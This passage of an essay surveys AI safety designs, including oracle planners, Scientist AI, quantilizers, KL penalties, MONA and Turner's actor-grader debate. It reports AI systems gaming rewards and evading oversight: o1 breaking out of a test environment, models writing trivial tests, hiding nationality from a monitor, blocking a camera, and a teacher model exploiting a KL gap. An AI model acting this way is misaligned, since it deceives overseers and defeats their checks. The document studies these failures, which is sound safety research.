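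A tool that only reports plans can still recommend a plan that makes it an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a short argument from 2014, counts the AI itself among the resources available to the person who wants the plan, along with money, energy and social influence. The AI may be better at many tasks than the others, so the most efficient plan may be to put it in charge.

### What a reviewer can check

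Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought a good deal about what people gain by approving an AI's suggestions, but had not made much progress on stating it precisely. A simple calculation gives part of the answer:

$$\text{odds of a bad plan after approval} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{share of bad plans that pass}}{\text{share of good plans that pass}}$$

Suppose one plan in a hundred is bad, and reviewers pass 10 per cent of the bad plans and 90 per cent of the good ones. Then about one approved plan in 900 is bad. But if the bad plans are of a kind that reviewers rarely notice, and 90 per cent of them pass too, one approved plan in a hundred is bad, the same proportion as before review.

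The planner's own summary can make human review less effective. Gwern cites Stuart Armstrong's point that a summary might leave out an important drawback or frame the plan in the most attractive light. Gwern adds that people check a tool less as they come to trust it, so a long run of good plans can also weaken review.

Some plans are also too large to check because of the contingencies that Soares described. A plan for 20 experiments in a row, each with two possible results, specifies the next experiment at just over a million points. A reviewer who spent a minute on each would need more than eight years of full-time work. Soares expects a planner to replace the branches with a reasoner, which makes the plan short enough to read, but the reviewer then approves a decision-maker without seeing its decisions.

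The alternative is to ask the planner for one experiment at a time and report each result back to it. A reviewer then has only 20 decisions to check. However, each step may look harmless when viewed without the rest of the strategy, and the planner and the people who follow its advice together behave much like an agent. The arrangement still has the advantage that people can stop after any step.

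Checking is easier than planning when a complete test of success exists and is easy to apply. Bostrom's example is mathematical problems whose answers are hard to find but quick to verify. Anyone can multiply two numbers to confirm that they are the factors of a third, and software can check every step of a formal proof, including one that an AI found. In these cases, it doesn't matter how the answer was found or whether the system that produced it was trustworthy. Bostrom notes that when checking takes a lot of work, people can verify a random sample of the answers. This gives a fair idea of how often the oracle is wrong, but it could easily miss a single disastrous answer.

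Plans for acting in the world can seldom be tested completely. A hospital can check in seconds that a courier's route exists and that its length is right. To check that the whole plan is acceptable, it must use its own world model to predict what else would happen. If that model is worse than the planner's, the hospital may miss effects that matter. Trying the plan on a small scale helps when any harm would show up early and people could reverse it, as with most new delivery routes. It helps much less when the worst effects would come late or all at once.

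### A predictor that chooses nothing

Bengio and colleagues propose going further than Karnofsky and building a system that does not select plans at all. Their "Scientist AI" has a world model that generates theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine that answers questions by averaging over those theories:

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_{T} P(T \mid D)\, P(Y \mid X, T)$$

Here $X$ is a question, $Y$ a possible answer, $D$ the data and $T$ a theory. A theory gets more weight if it predicts the data well and if it is short. Each extra bit in its description halves its starting weight, so ten extra bits of hidden instructions would cut that weight by a factor of 1,024.

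In the medicine case, someone would propose the motorcycle courier and ask how likely the courier is to arrive within 30 minutes and how likely to crash. If two theories fit the data equally well, and one gives a 20 per cent chance of a crash while the other gives none, the system reports 10 per cent. A system that used only one theory might have reported zero.

Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and the ability to act. Their proposed Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, have no goals, and act only by stating probabilities. In theory, each question has exactly one correct probability, so the system cannot choose an answer for its effect on the world. More computing power should bring its answers closer to the correct probabilities, whereas it can make the results worse for a planner with a bad criterion.

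Predictions can still change what they predict. An election forecast may shift votes, and each of several different forecasts might come true if people heard it. The proposed remedy is to ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. A prediction of the patient's death would then be correct only if the patient was going to die anyway. A second copy of the system could judge whether showing the answer would do harm. But the imagined situation must be consistent with the data. Otherwise the calculation amounts to dividing zero by zero, and any answer would satisfy the training objective.

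Much of the later work comes from LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025. According to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), the governments of Canada and Germany have given it 300 million Canadian dollars. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains how the training data would separate facts from opinions. The data would present measurements, proved theorems and the output of computer code as facts, and everything else as a record of who said it, where and when. A forecast about global temperatures in 2035 would therefore appear only as a particular source's statement, and the system would have to infer from the other evidence whether it is true.

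*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team that Bengio led, argues formally that a predictor trained on such data can forecast what agents will do without becoming an agent itself. The constraints that make it accurate are also supposed to penalize coordinated deception. For a predictor whose training succeeds, this addresses Bostrom's worry about a tool that develops its own goals. The guarantees do not stop anyone from using the predictor as a component of an agent.

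Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that if someone asks Scientist AI for plans of action, the dangers of goal-seeking could return even though the system has no formal reward. Sampling the plans most likely to succeed may resemble maximizing a reward, and if a goal is hard to reach safely, those plans may exploit loopholes in the safety rules. Someone could also ask repeatedly what an agent would do next, carry out each answer and feed back the result. In both cases, selection over plans still happens, but outside the predictor. A person who tries a million plans and keeps the one with the best forecast is also selecting for any forecasting errors that make a plan look good.

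Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, keep a creative generator but subject it to a neutral estimator of probabilities. The design can also serve as a guardrail that blocks another AI's proposed action if it estimates that the chance of harm is too high. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that such a filter cannot reliably block every harmful request to a more powerful AI, and that if the filter is equally capable, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted AI. The second objection is weaker if judging a plan takes less ability than devising one. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the predictor as one of several safeguards and would add independent checks, for example before an AI agent installs a software patch.

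### The price of a human reviewer

Even a safe planning oracle protects only the people who use it, and Gwern argues that most people won't, because they want results rather than advice. An investor, for example, would rather have the profit than an excellent tip that expires in a few microseconds. Yudkowsky had similarly observed that ordinary software doesn't ask permission every time it reallocates memory.

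Gwern's economic argument is based on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If one step of a process takes a fraction $h$ of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most $1/h$ times as fast. So if a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed.

Review also takes up a larger share of the total time as the planner gets faster. Suppose a planner takes nine minutes and a person takes one minute to approve the plan. Removing the person saves a tenth of the time. If the planner becomes a hundred times faster, it finishes in about five seconds while the person still takes a minute, so removing the person makes the whole process about twelve times as fast. This pressure can lead even careful people to drop review. Karnofsky himself suggested dropping reviews that had proved unnecessary.

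Gwern also uses chess to argue that reviewers stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. But chess is a special case because winning is all that matters and the program's criterion already captures it, so the human reviewer could add only skill. A reviewer who rejects the false alarm adds something the planner's criterion lacks, and that contribution remains even when the planner gets faster or more skilful.

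Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, as well as more useful, because a system that can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think will learn faster. He adds that an agent can always match a tool by only communicating, provided it has learned when acting is unhelpful. This comparison covers performance but not safety. Bengio and colleagues also dispute that science needs agents. Their system would suggest experiments based on how much each would probably teach, and people would run them. This would be slower, but people could refuse an experiment.

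Gwern has been largely right about the demand for agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are building agents because users want them and it makes business sense. It also argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more like agents, and mentions that OpenAI's o1 model broke out of a test environment to fix a faulty test. But o1 had the means to act, and a planner that could only report its plans could not have done the same.

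Karnofsky considered whether developers might race to build agents to gain power. He argued that such developers would also ignore safety theory, so the remedy was to stop them from launching unsafe agents. Bengio and colleagues likewise call for laws and international treaties alongside technical safeguards. A law could require a person to approve certain kinds of plan, but it would also have to give that person enough time and information to refuse.

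## The case for limiting how hard a planner optimizes

Among the five medicine plans, moving from the 34-minute drive to the courier saves 12 minutes and puts hardly anyone at risk. Only saving the last ten minutes requires a reckless driver or a hoax call. Some researchers think this pattern is common, and that an imperfect criterion ranks ordinary plans fairly well but goes badly wrong near the top of the ranking. If they are right, a planner could keep its imperfect criterion, and even its power to act, as long as it avoided the plans near the top. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives everyday examples of such criteria, including test scores for education and step counts for health.

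### Accepting a good enough plan

The simplest way to limit optimization is satisficing, which means accepting any plan that scores above a threshold. The 30-minute test for the medicine is one such threshold, and the false alarm passes it because a threshold doesn't penalize extreme plans.

A satisficer might also build a maximizer. A planner that has to deliver the medicine within 30 minutes could write a second program that minimizes delivery time and let it run the city's traffic. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) points out that maximizing can be an extremely effective way to satisfice.

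### Quantilizers

*New paper* announced a stricter proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, who presented it at a workshop in 2016. Taylor's "quantilizer" starts from a base policy, a reference for behaviour such as how likely people are to choose each plan. It ranks the plans by the criterion and keeps the top-scoring ones that together make up a fraction $q$ of the base policy's probability. It then picks one of those at random, in proportion to how likely the base policy was to choose it. If $q$ is 1, the quantilizer imitates the base policy. As $q$ shrinks towards zero, it behaves more and more like a maximizer over the plans that the base policy might choose.

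The safety guarantee takes two lines to derive. With $q$ at 1 per cent, the quantilizer discards 99 per cent of the base policy's probability and multiplies the rest by 100, so no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as before. In general, if $\gamma(\pi)$ is the base policy's probability of choosing plan $\pi$ and $Q(\pi)$ is the quantilizer's,

$$Q(\pi) \le \frac{\gamma(\pi)}{q}$$

Let $H(\pi)$ be the harm a plan would do, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by $H(\pi)$ and adding up over all plans gives

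$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[H] = \sum_{\pi} Q(\pi)\,H(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_{\pi} \gamma(\pi)\,H(\pi) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[H]$$

So the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the base policy. If one in a million of the base policy's plans is disastrous and $q$ is 1 per cent, the chance of a disaster is at most one in ten thousand. This bound holds even if the disastrous plans all score highest, in which case a maximizer would certainly pick one. It also holds without anyone knowing which plans are disastrous. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple.

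Suppose human dispatchers would send the medicine through the city centre 50 per cent of the time, by the ring road 35 per cent and by courier 14.9 per cent. They would speed through red lights 0.09 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm 0.01 per cent. A quantilizer based on them would do as follows:

| Fraction kept ($q$) | Average minutes | Chance of the speeding van or the false alarm |
|---|---|---|
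| 100% | 30.4 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 21.9 | 1% |
| 1% | 21.5 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 16.5 | 100% |

Keeping the top tenth of plans saves more than eight minutes at little risk. Narrowing that to the top hundredth saves about another half minute and makes an appalling plan ten times as likely. Demski and Garrabrant describe the setting as a knob. Turning it up seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, until there is a failure, which may be sudden.

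Taylor also proved that no other rule gives a better guarantee from the same information. If we know only the base policy's average harm, the worst case is that the harm lies in the plans whose probability the planner has increased by the largest factor. Raising the probability of every selected plan by the same factor minimizes this worst-case harm.

The proof assumes that people's behaviour makes up for what their criterion leaves out. *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition: a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but should not leave out mistakes the teacher often makes. The proof also assumes that the criterion's errors come mainly from scoring plans too high. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that if the unstated part of true value can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only plain imitation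 of the demonstrators keeps a guarantee.

Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately faulty criterion. In one, a hopping robot was scored on leaning forward, although the real aim was to travel without falling over. A system trained to maximize the score leaned forward and fell. Quantilizers that learned from recordings of human play beat the maximizers on true value in all three tasks. However, only the robot that kept the top 1 per cent of recordings did substantially better than plain imitation. On the other two tasks, driving a car out of a valley and playing video pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The guarantee applied only to pinball. These quantilizers only approximated the ideal rule, because they learned from a few hundred or a few thousand recordings, so the results are stronger evidence about the difficulty of building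 a quantilizer than about the theorem.

### Where the guarantee runs out

All the protection comes from the base policy, so somebody has to supply a safe one. A base policy that gives every possible plan the same weight would not be safe, because the top 1 per cent would include high-scoring plans that no person would consider. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers with this kind of uniform base policy in its analysis. The obvious alternative is a base policy that imitates people, but the imitation would have to be good even in situations they have never faced.

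Risk also accumulates over repeated choices. A planner that makes ten thousand independent choices, each with a one in ten thousand chance of disaster, has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster. The problem is worse when the choices are steps in a single plan. Ten successive choices with $q$ at 10 per cent can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely as under the base policy, so the planner can carry out a harmful strategy even though each step is ordinary. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

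Quantilizing over whole sequences restores the original bound. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to multi-step problems and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that the harms of different steps are independent. The false alarm violates that assumption, because a call about a suspicious package and a van waiting by an empty road are harmful only together.

A quantilizer's most serious limit is on tasks that the base policy rarely solves. If the base policy would propose a cure for cancer once in a billion attempts, $q$ has to be near one in a billion before the planner is likely to return it. The bound then allows a risk of disaster up to a billion times the base policy's, which is no protection. A careful, humanlike plan generator has the same weakness on very hard tasks.

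A quantilizer could build a maximizer. MIRI argues that it will avoid doing so if such delegation would be bizarre under its base policy. That seems right for a base policy that imitates hospital dispatchers, but less so for one that imitates AI engineers, whose job is to build optimizers. Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own restraint when it improves itself or builds new agents. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

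### A larger target

Gillen (2023) argues in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* that a planner doesn't need a complete criterion, provided it searches no harder than the criterion's reliability allows.

Taylor had already made a simple version of the argument. Suppose people test a criterion on ordinary plans and find that its scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, are off by 0.001 on average. By the same reasoning as for harm, the average error among the plans a quantilizer selects is at most $0.001/q$. If $q$ is 1 per cent, the average error is at most 0.1, which is tolerable, but if $q$ is 0.1 per cent, it could be as high as 1, and the scores might be meaningless. People can therefore use the measured error to choose $q$ instead of guessing.

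Gillen's version uses a criterion that gives each plan a score and an uncertainty for that score. The planner then chooses the mix of plans with the best guaranteed value, given how wrong the criterion might be. The result is often a quantilizer, but when the highest scores are too uncertain, the best mix excludes the top-ranked plans.

This approach is attractive in practice because uncertainty may be much easier to learn than values. A criterion trained on ratings of ordinary deliveries doesn't need a term for panic or evacuated streets. The uncertainty in its scores only has to increase as outcomes get further from its training examples. Gillen hopes that a system like this could work on a single task, such as running an experiment or solving a mathematical problem, without a description of everything else people care about.

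This is a good reply to the claim that no safe wish is smaller than an entire human morality, at least for wishes that the base policy can already grant fairly often. The reply still depends on the test plans resembling those the planner will consider in use. Gillen also accepts that a system of this kind might build a maximizer, and suggests penalizing plans that gain much more power than expected. For some kinds of imperfect criterion, moderate optimization has also been proved to beat both none and the maximum.

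### Penalties for straying from a base policy

Developers of language models already use a related method. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its behaviour, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

$$\max_{Q}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[C] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \gamma), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \gamma) = \sum_{\pi} Q(\pi)\,\ln\frac{Q(\pi)}{\gamma(\pi)}$$

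Here $C$ is the criterion's score and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in nats how much evidence an observer would get, on average, that the behaviour came from $Q$ and not from the base policy. A quantilizer that keeps the top 1 per cent has a divergence of $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats. If the base policy would never choose a plan, any chance that $Q$ chooses it makes the divergence infinite, so a finite limit on the divergence rules the plan out.

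*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) objects that the base policy is a model that predicts the trusted people, not the people themselves. Suppose dispatchers would never raise a false alarm, but the model has too little data to rule one out and gives it a probability of one in a thousand. A planner that always raises the false alarm then has an infinite KL divergence from the dispatchers but a divergence of only 6.9 nats from the model.

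They prove that this gap can let almost any behaviour through. Their idealized predictor weighs every computable theory of how people act and, like Scientist AI, halves a theory's weight for each extra bit. Any theory that fits the data can be given an extra clause, under which people do whatever maximizes the score once some new kind of event happens. The event has never happened, so the altered theory fits the data equally well. The clause is short because "maximize the score" is a simple instruction. If it takes 20 bits, the altered theory has at least about a millionth of the weight of the original. A planner can therefore wait for the event and then maximize, with a total divergence from the predictor of around 14 nats. Once it has reached that total, continuing to maximize adds almost nothing.

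More training data barely helps. The planner only needs a new event that is simple to describe, and such events keep occurring. The paper proves that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. Makers of self-driving cars have a similar problem with unprecedented road conditions, even with enormous datasets.

Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment in which the language model Mixtral played a student and a second system, also based on Mixtral, was trained to play the teacher. The teacher received more reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as more positive. The researchers capped the teacher's divergence from ordinary Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With the 20-nat cap, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies were rated neutral,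 which gave the teacher half the maximum reward each time. The first few silences used up much of the allowed divergence, but later ones added very little. With the 10-nat cap, the teacher did the same thing less consistently.

GPT-3.5, another language model, compared the transcripts and rated ordinary Mixtral's teaching above the 20-nat teacher's 89 per cent of the time and above the 10-nat teacher's 85 per cent of the time. A limit of 10 nats roughly allows behaviour that the base policy would show once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. So the teacher's behaviour had probably moved further from that of real people than from the base policy, which is only a model of them.

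The experiment showed a planner exploiting an imitator's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. It did not test the claim that strategies for near-maximal reward are simple to describe, and a silent teacher is not a catastrophe. Penalties can also fail for a purely statistical reason, when extremely large errors in the criterion are not rare enough.

*How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a forum discussion, is more hopeful about current training methods. It argues that a model trained to take grandma out of a burning building through the front door will generally not blow up the building, unless similar strategies have worked for it before. A commenter replied that the KL penalty mostly acts on sentences, so a model could still write long, beautiful paragraphs whose natural conclusion is to cheat.

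Cohen and colleagues would replace the predictor with a more cautious one, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible theory assigns it. If the true theory is among those considered, the model never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted people have of taking it, so a planner that stays close to the model stays at least as close to the people. The probabilities can add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system requests help from a person. In theory, these requests become rarer over time. But nobody knows how to compute a usable version, and the researchers accept that the approach could limit superhuman performance.

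### Approval one step at a time

Another way to limit optimization is to shorten its reach in time. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method for this, whose full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it. MONA rewards it only for its immediate result, $r$, plus an overseer's judgment, $A$, of how useful it will be later:

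$$\text{ordinary: } \max_{a_i}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j \ge i} r(s_j, a_j)\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } \max_{a_i}\; r(s_i, a_i) + A(s_i, a_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$ and $a_i$ is the action. The agent can still follow long plans, but the foresight comes from the overseer. If the first step of the false alarm is a call about a suspicious package, training rewards that call only if the overseer thinks it is useful, even though it would have led to a 12-minute delivery. This partly answers the worry that each step of a harmful strategy may look harmless on its own, because training no longer rewards the agent for how the steps combine.

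The researchers, at Google DeepMind, compared the two methods on three tasks, giving both the same rewards:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made the second step easy. It scored high on its own tests and badly on hidden ones. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests and higher on the hidden ones.
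- A language model summarized a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor noticed nothing. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.
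- In a simple grid world, an agent had to push one block into a hole while a camera watched. With a long enough planning horizon, it learned to block the camera with one block and score twice. The MONA agent did not. Even when the researchers added a lot of noise to the approval, some intermediate horizon still gave good performance without cheating.

The approval has to be based on a prediction, not on what actually happens. When the researchers based it on the decisions of a fixed copy of the loan model, the summarizer learned to influence that copy through its tone, and the cheating returned.

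MONA does nothing to prevent cheating within a single step, such as flattering a user or persuading the overseer that a bad action is good. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step small enough to judge accurately, but they admit that this may severely constrain a very capable system. The method also removes an incentive without guaranteeing how the model will behave, since a model could have learned long-term goals in some other way. The three tasks were small, and both language tasks had only two steps. But cheating emerged in all three under ordinary training, even though the overseer's rewards were the same as under MONA.

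### Giving up performance

In the programming task, the better model scored worse on the researchers' training metric. They could tell it was better only because they had kept hidden tests. A developer without such tests would probably choose the model that cheats. A developer tuning a quantilizer faces the same problem, because each increase in optimization brings a visible gain, and the harm may not show until much later. Gillen concedes that a limit on optimization will be tempting to bypass.

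Farquhar and colleagues thought developers could still detect and correct the failures of January 2025 systems, so they did not recommend MONA for those systems except where a developer could not tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures. They advised more monitoring first, but warned against using a weak monitor's output as a reward in ordinary training, which they compared to treating an infection with weak antibiotics that leave the resistant bacteria alive. AI systems have become far more capable since January 2025, so the exception may now cover more cases.

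Limiting optimization sacrifices the most value when the criterion is good. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it, and a quantilizer based on human players would hardly ever have chosen it. But the rules of Go define winning exactly, so there was no hidden harm to guard against. When the criterion is poor, a limit sacrifices little true value and may even increase it, as in the programming task. Developers therefore have a reason to accept limits on tasks where they know the criterion is unreliable, but much less reason where they wrongly believe it is good, which is where a limit would help most.

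## The case that agents need not maximize an evaluation of plans

Quantilizers and KL penalties keep a criterion that scores plans but limit the search for high scores. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had earlier proved theorems about when optimal plans seek power, proposes changing the agent's aim instead. In three essays from 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker, he argues that a capable agent doesn't have to aim at high scores at all, and that some of the worst problems in alignment come from assuming it does.

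### An actor and a grader

Turner's target is a design with two parts: an actor that proposes plans and a grader that scores them. Suppose people want diamonds. They build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce, and they succeed in building an actor whose only aim is to find

$$\arg\max_{p} \; G(p)$$

where $G(p)$ is the grade for plan $p$. This actor cares about diamonds only insofar as they raise the grade. If some plan makes no diamonds but exploits a mistake in $G$ and outscores every honest plan, then that is the plan the actor is looking for.

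The grader could be a device that the actor can tamper with, but it could also be a mathematical function, such as how highly Albert Einstein would rate the plan after thinking about it for a while. Turner objects to a finished agent that aims at grades, not to grading an AI during training. Developers can reward a robot whenever it touches a diamond, and the robot may come to care about diamonds rather than rewards.

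The argument relies on the optimizer's curse. Anyone who scores many options imperfectly and picks the top one tends to pick an option whose score is too high, and more options make this worse. Turner thinks the effect is mild in everyday choices, where someone choosing between three research projects might reject the best one because they were grumpy when they considered it. But a search over all possible plans includes plans that would manipulate the grader. Even if the grader were a panel of enhanced humans who studied each plan for 5,000 years, some plan would impair their thinking as they studied it and lead them to give it an enormous score. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on alignment, replied that a sensible panel would spend the first 4,999 years improving itself, then refuse to look at the plan if doing so still felt unsafe. Turner answered that this procedure would still have to be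 perfectly robust, or the actor would find a plan that defeats it.

Turner expects a superintelligent actor to fool the grader however simple the goal is. His examples are producing diamonds, petting dogs and moving a single strawberry, all much simpler than human morality. His diagnosis differs from Yudkowsky's in the story of the burning building, where the problem is how much a safe wish has to include. Turner is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of equal intelligence, and about 90 per cent confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor.

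Some graders cannot be fooled, such as one that gives 1 to a single exact way of sitting in a chair and chewing gum and 0 to everything else, but then somebody has already written the plan. Turner therefore narrowed the claim to say that nobody knows how to design a maximizer that picks a plan that does what people wanted and that they could not have specified themselves. He doesn't think anyone needs to find out how. His related essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, calls robust grading unnecessary as well as extremely hard.

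### Two schoolchildren

Turner introduces his alternative with a parable. A mother wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. She could make him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as hard work and good behaviour, or she could make him care about the work and the behaviour themselves. At first, both versions of the boy act the same way. As the first one gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and that his model of her gives slightly higher ratings to plans that keep him near the gym. Eventually he works out her whole evaluation procedure and finds that making a certain pattern of scribbles on a blackboard, with his head tilted at 63 degrees, would earn a rating of ten million, while a good day's work earns eight or nine. The second boy, even if he is just as clever, has no reason to make the scribbles because they aren't hard work.

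In Turner's account of the second boy's first morning, the boy's friends are talking about a video game. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about it in his maths class and learn less, so he asks one of them about a homework problem and starts walking away. He has planned, because he predicted consequences and chose between them, but he never looked for the plan he would rate most highly.

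In Turner's account, values are influences on decisions, formed by past rewards and each active only in some situations. They affect what an agent thinks about next as well as what it does, which is supposed to protect it from fooling itself. An agent that values diamonds could spend an hour improving its method of making them or imagining a superintelligence that argues persuasively for its own construction. If it can predict that imagining this would leave it persuaded but without diamonds, it has a reason not to start.

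Vivek Hebbar, another commenter, suggested a neat way to see how this could work. Suppose an agent has an evaluation $E$ that roughly tracks what it really wants. Now use $E$ to score the plan "search as widely as possible, then do whatever $E$ scores highest". If the agent knows that a very wide search would turn up plans that $E$ overrates, this plan gets a low score. An agent can therefore use an evaluation to decide against maximizing that evaluation. (Turner doubts that people have a hidden ideal for $E$ to track, but he accepts the rest.)

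The second boy can still make terrible mistakes. Tailcalled imagined him reading popular neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. Turner agreed that this could happen. He also accepted that one of an agent's values might mislead another, as when someone who wants a golden laptop tells themselves that buying it would help the economy. He claims only that such an agent isn't looking for its own errors, whereas the grade-seeking actor is looking for errors in the grader.

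Turner also sketched the alternative as a short program. It starts with an empty plan, draws five possible modifications from a generative model, and adopts the first whose predicted consequences contain more of what the agent values. This agent has a criterion for choosing plans, and Turner denies only that such a criterion must be right about every possible plan.

### Where the few candidates come from

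Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that considering only two or three plans doesn't make an agent safe, because something had to generate them. Suppose an evaluation badly overrates one plan in a million. Three plans drawn at random have about a three in a million chance of including an overrated one, while ten million plans almost certainly include one. But no useful planner draws its plans at random. If training has shaped the generator to suggest plans that score well, it may have learned to suggest overrated ones, and choosing among three could then be as dangerous as searching through ten million.

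Shah considered several reasons why the generator might be safe. It could stick to plans very similar to ones that people or AIs have already tried, which would help for a while, but eventually people will want novel plans. It could draw from a safe subset, but then somebody has to specify the subset. Or perhaps nothing selects the plans very strongly, in which case Shah suspects the AI isn't very capable.

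A related exchange in the comments makes the issue more precise. One proposed agent samples whole futures $h$ with probability

$$P(h) = \frac{e^{U(h)/T}}{\sum_{h'} e^{U(h')/T}}$$

where $U(h)$ is the agent's score for a future and $T$ sets how random the choice is. This agent favours every future that would score highly, including those that would do so by mistake. The reply was that a realistic agent would learn its generator from futures that had worked out well before, and its evaluation is likely to be fairly accurate about futures like those. A generator can favour some futures because they scored well in the past without favouring everything that would score well.

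Sampling from all possible images in proportion to the exponential of a face classifier's scores could easily produce a meaningless pattern that scores highly, but taking the highest-scoring of five images from a model trained on photographs of faces will usually produce a face. A quantilizer gets much the same protection from its base policy and has the same weakness on very hard tasks.

### Wrong values instead of wrong grades

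Shah's main objection was that the parable assumes away the hardest part. The mother might try to make her son value hard work and end up with a boy who values difficult challenges, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse marks. Shah thought that any intelligent system's plans are strongly selected for something, and that the results are bad if it is the wrong thing. In Shah's view, Turner had described the risk that an actor tricks its grader but left out the risk that Turner's agent has different values from the ones people wanted.

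Turner replied that values don't have to be exact. He described a person's liking for candy as thousands of small learned tendencies, such as salivating at the word "candy" when hungry. A person who lost one of these tendencies would still like candy. Similarly, one pupil may care slightly more about marks and another slightly more about learning, and both will probably do well at school. But a grader does have to be exact, because one greatly overrated plan is enough to make it fail if the actor searches widely.

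Shah agreed that losing one small tendency would do little harm, but he worried that training might instil the wrong value. If someone mistook pictures of diamonds for real ones and rewarded an AI for producing them, the AI might come to value the pictures. Or it might learn to value pretty, transparent rocks and eventually fill the universe with clear quartz. Turner had stressed that an agent's values direct its search rather than being the target of it, and Shah thought this was why wrong values are dangerous.

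Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, asked who decides what counts as an adversarial plan. If a programmer and an AI both value diamonds but understand them differently, a plan that the programmer sees as exploiting a loophole can seem to the AI like a brilliant new way to make diamonds. The AI's care not to fool itself doesn't help, because by its own standards it hasn't been fooled. Byrnes said the conflict between programmer and AI remained but had moved out of view.

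In the medicine example, an agent that values fast deliveries and has never learned to value anything about the rest of the city can adopt the false-alarm plan without deceiving itself, since the medicine really will arrive in 12 minutes. Turner's safeguard works against mistakes the agent would regret, so it wouldn't prevent this plan, which the agent wouldn't regret.

Byrnes also thought that Turner's real complaint was about simple graders that never change and ignore whether a plan seems sketchy. A grader built from a billion remembered patterns could lose a few and work just as well, like the person who likes candy. After they talked, Turner attributed the apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing. He added a note that he objected to agents whose main or only aim is a high grade, not to every agent that uses a grader. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with their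 brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a grader, but their aim is to have fun.

### How an agent thinks and how it came to think that way

Charles Foster, who defended Turner's position in a long exchange with Shah, separated two questions. One is how the finished agent makes decisions, and the other is how developers get it to make them that way. Developers who want a grade-seeking actor have to give it the right aim and also build a grader that it can't exploit. Developers who want an agent that values diamonds only have to give it the right aim. Another commenter put the comparison as a sum:

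$$d_{\text{values}} = d_{\text{instil}} \qquad\qquad d_{\text{grader}} = d_{\text{instil}} + d_{\text{evaluate}}$$

where each $d$ is a difficulty. If difficulties can't be negative, the grader can never be the easier option.

Shah accepted that one side had two problems and the other had one, but argued that $d_{\text{evaluate}}$ is close to zero for anyone who has solved the first problem. To teach an AI to value diamonds, people have to judge its plans accurately during training, or they will reward the pictures. If they can do that, they already have a robust grader. Shah challenged Foster to find a method that instils the right values without also providing such a grader.

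One possible difference is how long the grader has to stay accurate. If an actor seeks high grades, its grader must correctly judge every plan the actor ever thinks of, including those it thinks of after becoming far more intelligent than people. A grader used only in training has to be accurate only about the plans that come up then. Shah replied that it isn't obviously safe to let an agent with good values become smarter either, since plenty of people would destroy themselves if they could edit their own brains. He added that a good grader would reject any plan to make the actor much smarter without improving the grader to match.

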